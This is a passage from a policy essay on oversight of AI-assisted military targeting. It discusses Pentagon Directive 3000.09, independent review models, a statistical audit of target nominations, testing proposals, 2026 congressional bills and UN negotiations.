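Even a good review can soon be out of date, so the lawyers would need to review the program again after every significant change to its purpose, cut-off, criteria or training data.

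The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems (Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use.

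The directive generally does not cover a program that gives an officer a ranked list of names, because the program does not itself attack anyone. Under the 2023 version, a missile that picks out tanks by itself therefore needs more senior approval than a program that nominates thousands of people. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that extending the directive to target lists and strike planning would be a "big change". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive.

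### Outsiders who can see secret evidence

In December 2006 Israel's Supreme Court declined to ban or approve all of the army's targeted killings of suspected militants and instead set conditions for them. The army needed well-founded information about each person and could not kill someone it could reasonably arrest. After each attack, a thorough and independent investigation had to examine the circumstances of the strike and whether the army had identified the right person. The state had to compensate innocent victims in appropriate cases.

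This duty to investigate does not depend on a complaint, which helps when families cannot know what to complain about. But the court left the design of the investigating body largely to the state. The best-known investigation concerned Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas military leader. In July 2002, Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in Gaza City, killing him and more than a dozen civilians. The government appointed a commission in 2008, later chaired by a retired Supreme Court judge who served with two former security officials. The commission could see classified material and question those involved, but it could only make recommendations. In 2011 it blamed faulty intelligence for the civilian deaths and recommended no action against anyone. A three-year inquiry into one strike can be very thorough, but no state could investigate thousands of strikes this way.

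The United Nations Ombudsperson reviews a sanctions list of people whom the Security Council links to al-Qaeda or the Islamic State. The Council freezes their assets and bans them from travelling. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the measures that applied these sanctions to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, partly because he had no chance to answer the evidence. The Council created the Ombudsperson's office the next year.

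A listed person can petition the Ombudsperson, who collects information from governments, tells the petitioner as much of the case as those governments allow, and decides whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name is removed after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it or one member refers the case to the Security Council. In the office's first decade, states never overturned a recommendation to remove a name.

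The Ombudsperson cannot force a government to share secret evidence, but a government that withholds it risks losing the listing because the remaining evidence may be too weak. In Bilal Abdul Kareem's lawsuit, the government had the opposite incentive, because withholding the evidence helped it get the case dismissed.

The sanctions list is public, so people know when to petition. For a secret target list, a reviewer could accept petitions from anyone who feared being on it and tell every petitioner that the review was complete and any necessary correction had been made. A 2022 American executive order set up a similar system for Europeans who believe that US intelligence agencies misused their data. Petitioners would not learn whether they were in danger, but the review could get them removed from the list.

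In a court case, a security-cleared advocate can read the secret evidence and challenge it in a closed hearing, but only the judge can issue orders. Britain introduced these advocates in 1997 for deportations on national security grounds and extended them to ordinary civil claims in 2013. After reading the evidence, the advocate generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the person she is helping. The repairman's advocate might therefore see records of his calls to three fighters and never learn that they were about generators. In 2009 Britain's highest court eased this problem in cases about restrictions on terrorism suspects by requiring the government to tell the suspect enough to give the advocate effective instructions.

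An advocate could have read the government's file on Kareem and told the judge whether he was on the kill list. But his case ultimately failed for lack of standing, so the court would have had to appoint the advocate before ruling on that question.

### Auditing the criteria

An audit could borrow from all of these models and still be practical for a large targeting programme. It would have two parts, because a nomination can be wrong even when staff followed the criteria.

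First, a panel of lawyers with security clearances, from outside the chain of command, would decide whether the criteria are lawful. They would not need any names, and could ask officials how the rules would classify a fighter's driver, a police officer in a town that Hamas governs, or a smuggler who pays a gang for permission to leave a beach. The panel would also need the working version of the rules, including the software's cut-off and the summary that commanders receive, because these may differ from the official text.

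This part of the audit needs no statistics, because one unlawful rule makes every nomination that depends on it suspect. The panel could publish its conclusion without revealing a source or a living target. The panel would also need the power to suspend an unlawful rule, because officials could ignore a recommendation, as officers ignored the warning about children before the 2016 strike in Mosul.

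Governments would probably resist such a panel most strongly where the legality of the whole campaign is in dispute. In the boat strikes, the panel would have to decide whether an armed conflict exists before it could approve any membership rule. A president who claims to be at war is unlikely to give a panel of lawyers the power to reject that claim.

### Auditing a sample of nominations

The second part of the audit would check whether staff and software applied the criteria correctly. Auditors would draw nominations at random from the complete log and investigate each one. If a share *p* of all nominations is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 10 per cent wrong and a sample of 29, that chance is 0.9<sup>29</sup>, or about 5 per cent, so the auditors would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

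Finding no errors in a sample of 29 nominations is weak evidence of a very low error rate, because auditors would get that result three times in four even if 1 per cent of nominations were wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, they need to check about 300 nominations and find no errors.

| Nominations checked | Chance of finding an error if 10% are wrong | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong | If no errors, 95% confident the rate is below |
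|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 95% | 25% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 3% |
| 299 | over 99.9% | 95% | 1% |

The required sample hardly grows with the size of the target list. A list of 1,000 names needs about 260 clean files, and a list of 100,000 needs about 299. Five auditors can finish 299 files in 12 weeks if each file takes one auditor a day.

Requiring a sample with no errors is a harsh standard, because a system with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would pass only 22 per cent of the time. Auditors could instead allow one error in a sample of 473 files. That test gives the same confidence, and the same system would pass it 32 per cent of the time. Auditors would also need separate samples for groups whose error rates might differ, such as names added after a commander lowered the cut-off.

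Sampling can measure how reliable a targeting process is, but it is a poor way to prevent a rare disaster. If the school in Minab was the only wrong entry among 1,000 targets, a random sample of 299 would have had about a 30 per cent chance of including it. For fixed sites, it makes more sense to compare every entry with current maps and images.

### Records and secret labels

Auditors can do this only if the military keeps the right records from the start. For each nomination, the records need to show which versions of the criteria and software staff used, how old the data were, the score and cut-off, what the human reviewers saw, how long they took and what they decided. Rejected nominations need to be included too, because a reviewer who never rejects anyone is probably not checking carefully. The records also need to show whether software played any part, which Central Command could not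 establish for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

The auditors should choose the sample themselves, because an agency that chooses its own files can leave out embarrassing ones. The military could also send them a cryptographic hash of the log every day so that they can detect later changes. The hash is a short code, computed from the whole log, that changes if anyone alters an entry but does not reveal the contents.

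Secret labels could make the audit fail even if the log is perfect. One of the three supposed fighters the repairman called may really be a shopkeeper whom an informant falsely accused. Auditors who accept the agency's label would miss that error, as SKYNET's tests would have.

A larger sample does not correct for wrong nominations that auditors fail to recognise. If they recognise only half, finding no errors in a sample of 299 shows that the true error rate is below about 2 per cent, not 1 per cent. If they recognise a tenth, the limit is about 10 per cent, and if they recognise none, the sample gives no information about the error rate.

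Auditors need to see the sources behind the labels and to look for evidence the agency did not collect. Visiting a suspect's employer before a strike might alert the suspect, but after the strike auditors can interview relatives and colleagues, as reporters did in Kabul and Mosul. An audit of completed strikes is therefore likely to be more accurate than one of pending nominations, although it comes too late for the people those strikes killed.

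### Calls for a halt and for independent testing

Some organisations want states to stop using the software first and design safeguards afterwards. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, the British group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, called for states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. It wants the rules to require traceability, make states disclose which AI targeting functions they use and the resulting harm, and let people keep their personal data out of these systems.

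Human Rights Watch recommends a similar moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Its conditions for lifting the moratorium include reliable and traceable systems, suitable data, and a pace that human users can manage. It also wants states to develop common practices for testing, auditing and reviewing strikes, and to give victims an accessible way to seek redress.

States that defend the technology say it could protect civilians better. Article 36 replies that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm people have suffered, and that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. The reply is fair, although the Somalia figures do not show that Maven increased civilian deaths either. The case for a halt is strongest for those who think the military should bear the burden of proof. A halt would also need inspectors, because Southern Command, for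 example, refuses to say whether it uses AI to find boats.

*Testing the Limits* also puts the burden on states but proposes independent testing before deployment. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, wrote it with Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University. They argue that AI companies mostly test models in controlled settings, which reveals little about how the models perform in a command post under pressure. They think testers should examine the model together with its data, its interface, the officers who use it and the speed at which they work.

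One test would give trained officers 500 nominations to review at their usual pace, including 50 that the testers know to be wrong. The testers would count how many of the 50 the officers caught and how many valid nominations they rejected. Because the testers planted the errors, they would know the right answers without having to trust a secret label. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

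Such tests could show whether AI tools improve accuracy, which the Pentagon's own claims do not establish. The Pentagon told Congress that an AI assistant had cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise but, as Shoker and Dorsey point out, saving time is not the same as improving accuracy.

### Bills and questions in Congress

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares bills on military AI that several U.S. senators introduced in May and June 2026. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, explicitly covers AI that recommends targets for lethal operations. Before the military could deploy such a system, a very senior official would have to certify in writing that it had passed realistic tests and a legal review, and that its logs were good enough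 for later investigations. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first using a new category of system, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

The notice would describe the system, summarise the tests and identify the people accountable for it. It would not include individual nominations, so the committees could question the testing but could not tell whether the repairman belonged on the list.

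Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive a ban on autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgment, but only if the weapons made no more errors than trained human operators doing similar work. The comparison is sensible, but nobody has a reliable human error rate for target nomination, so testers would have to measure error rates for both people and software. If software were wrong 10 per cent of the time and people 5 per cent, testers would need about 435 nominations from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

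Parts of these bills have reached the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate committee's version would require covered systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, Liang reported, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a provision extending Pentagon policy, including Directive 3000.09, to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. This would close the directive's main gap, but how well would depend on the rules the Pentagon wrote.

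By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers usually vote on a compromise in December or January.

Just Security found important omissions in the Senate bills. The bills mainly cover autonomous weapons and the final decision to attack, with much less on how AI shapes a target file earlier. They do not limit the pace of operations or require an investigation when an AI system contributes to civilian deaths. Few of them specify what records investigators would need to reconstruct a decision, so the military might satisfy a logging rule with a log that is useless for an audit.

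Congress can also ask questions without passing a law. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) proposed questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. On the boat strikes, POGO's *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes* urged lawmakers to find out whether officials had followed Pentagon procedures for identifying targets and approving attacks. In a closed hearing, members could usefully ask how often officers reject the software's nominations and who outside the command has read the criteria. Members can threaten to withhold money if they get no answer, but the Pentagon still had not released its Minab findings months after senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds.

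### The United Nations talks

The main United Nations negotiations concern autonomous weapons, so they would probably not cover a system like Lavender even if they succeeded. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon, met in Geneva. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the parties decide by consensus, so opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

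The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

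A separate set of UN discussions does include decision-support systems, but it is much further from producing enforceable rules. States held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 under a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, and Human Rights Watch wrote its recommendations for that meeting.

### Military objections on speed and security

Commanders worry that reviews built for slow campaigns would fail in a large war. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system designed for counter-insurgency was unlikely to be useful against a rival like China, because operations would be much faster and larger. William Bender, another retired Air Force general, supported oversight by Congress but told the magazine that the challenge would be to loosen restrictions quickly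 enough as the technology improved.

Their concern is reasonable for checks that come before each attack. A rule that gave every nomination a day of outside review would be unworkable if an enemy were firing missiles. The concern applies much less to testing in peacetime or auditing a sample of nominations afterwards. Neither would delay a strike, and a bigger war would not require a much larger audit sample. The military would mainly have to spare some staff to answer the auditors' questions.

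The security objection is stronger. A complete log of nominations and their sources would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Edward Snowden and Daniel Hale both had authorised access to the secrets they leaked. But the military already keeps most of this information in its target folders, and a few auditors could read the sampled files in a secure building without taking copies.

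Publishing detailed results could also help an enemy. If an army revealed that its detector failed in snow or on tanks without turrets, its opponents could exploit the weakness. The auditors could keep such details classified and publish only the overall error rate, the sample size and whether the criteria were lawful.
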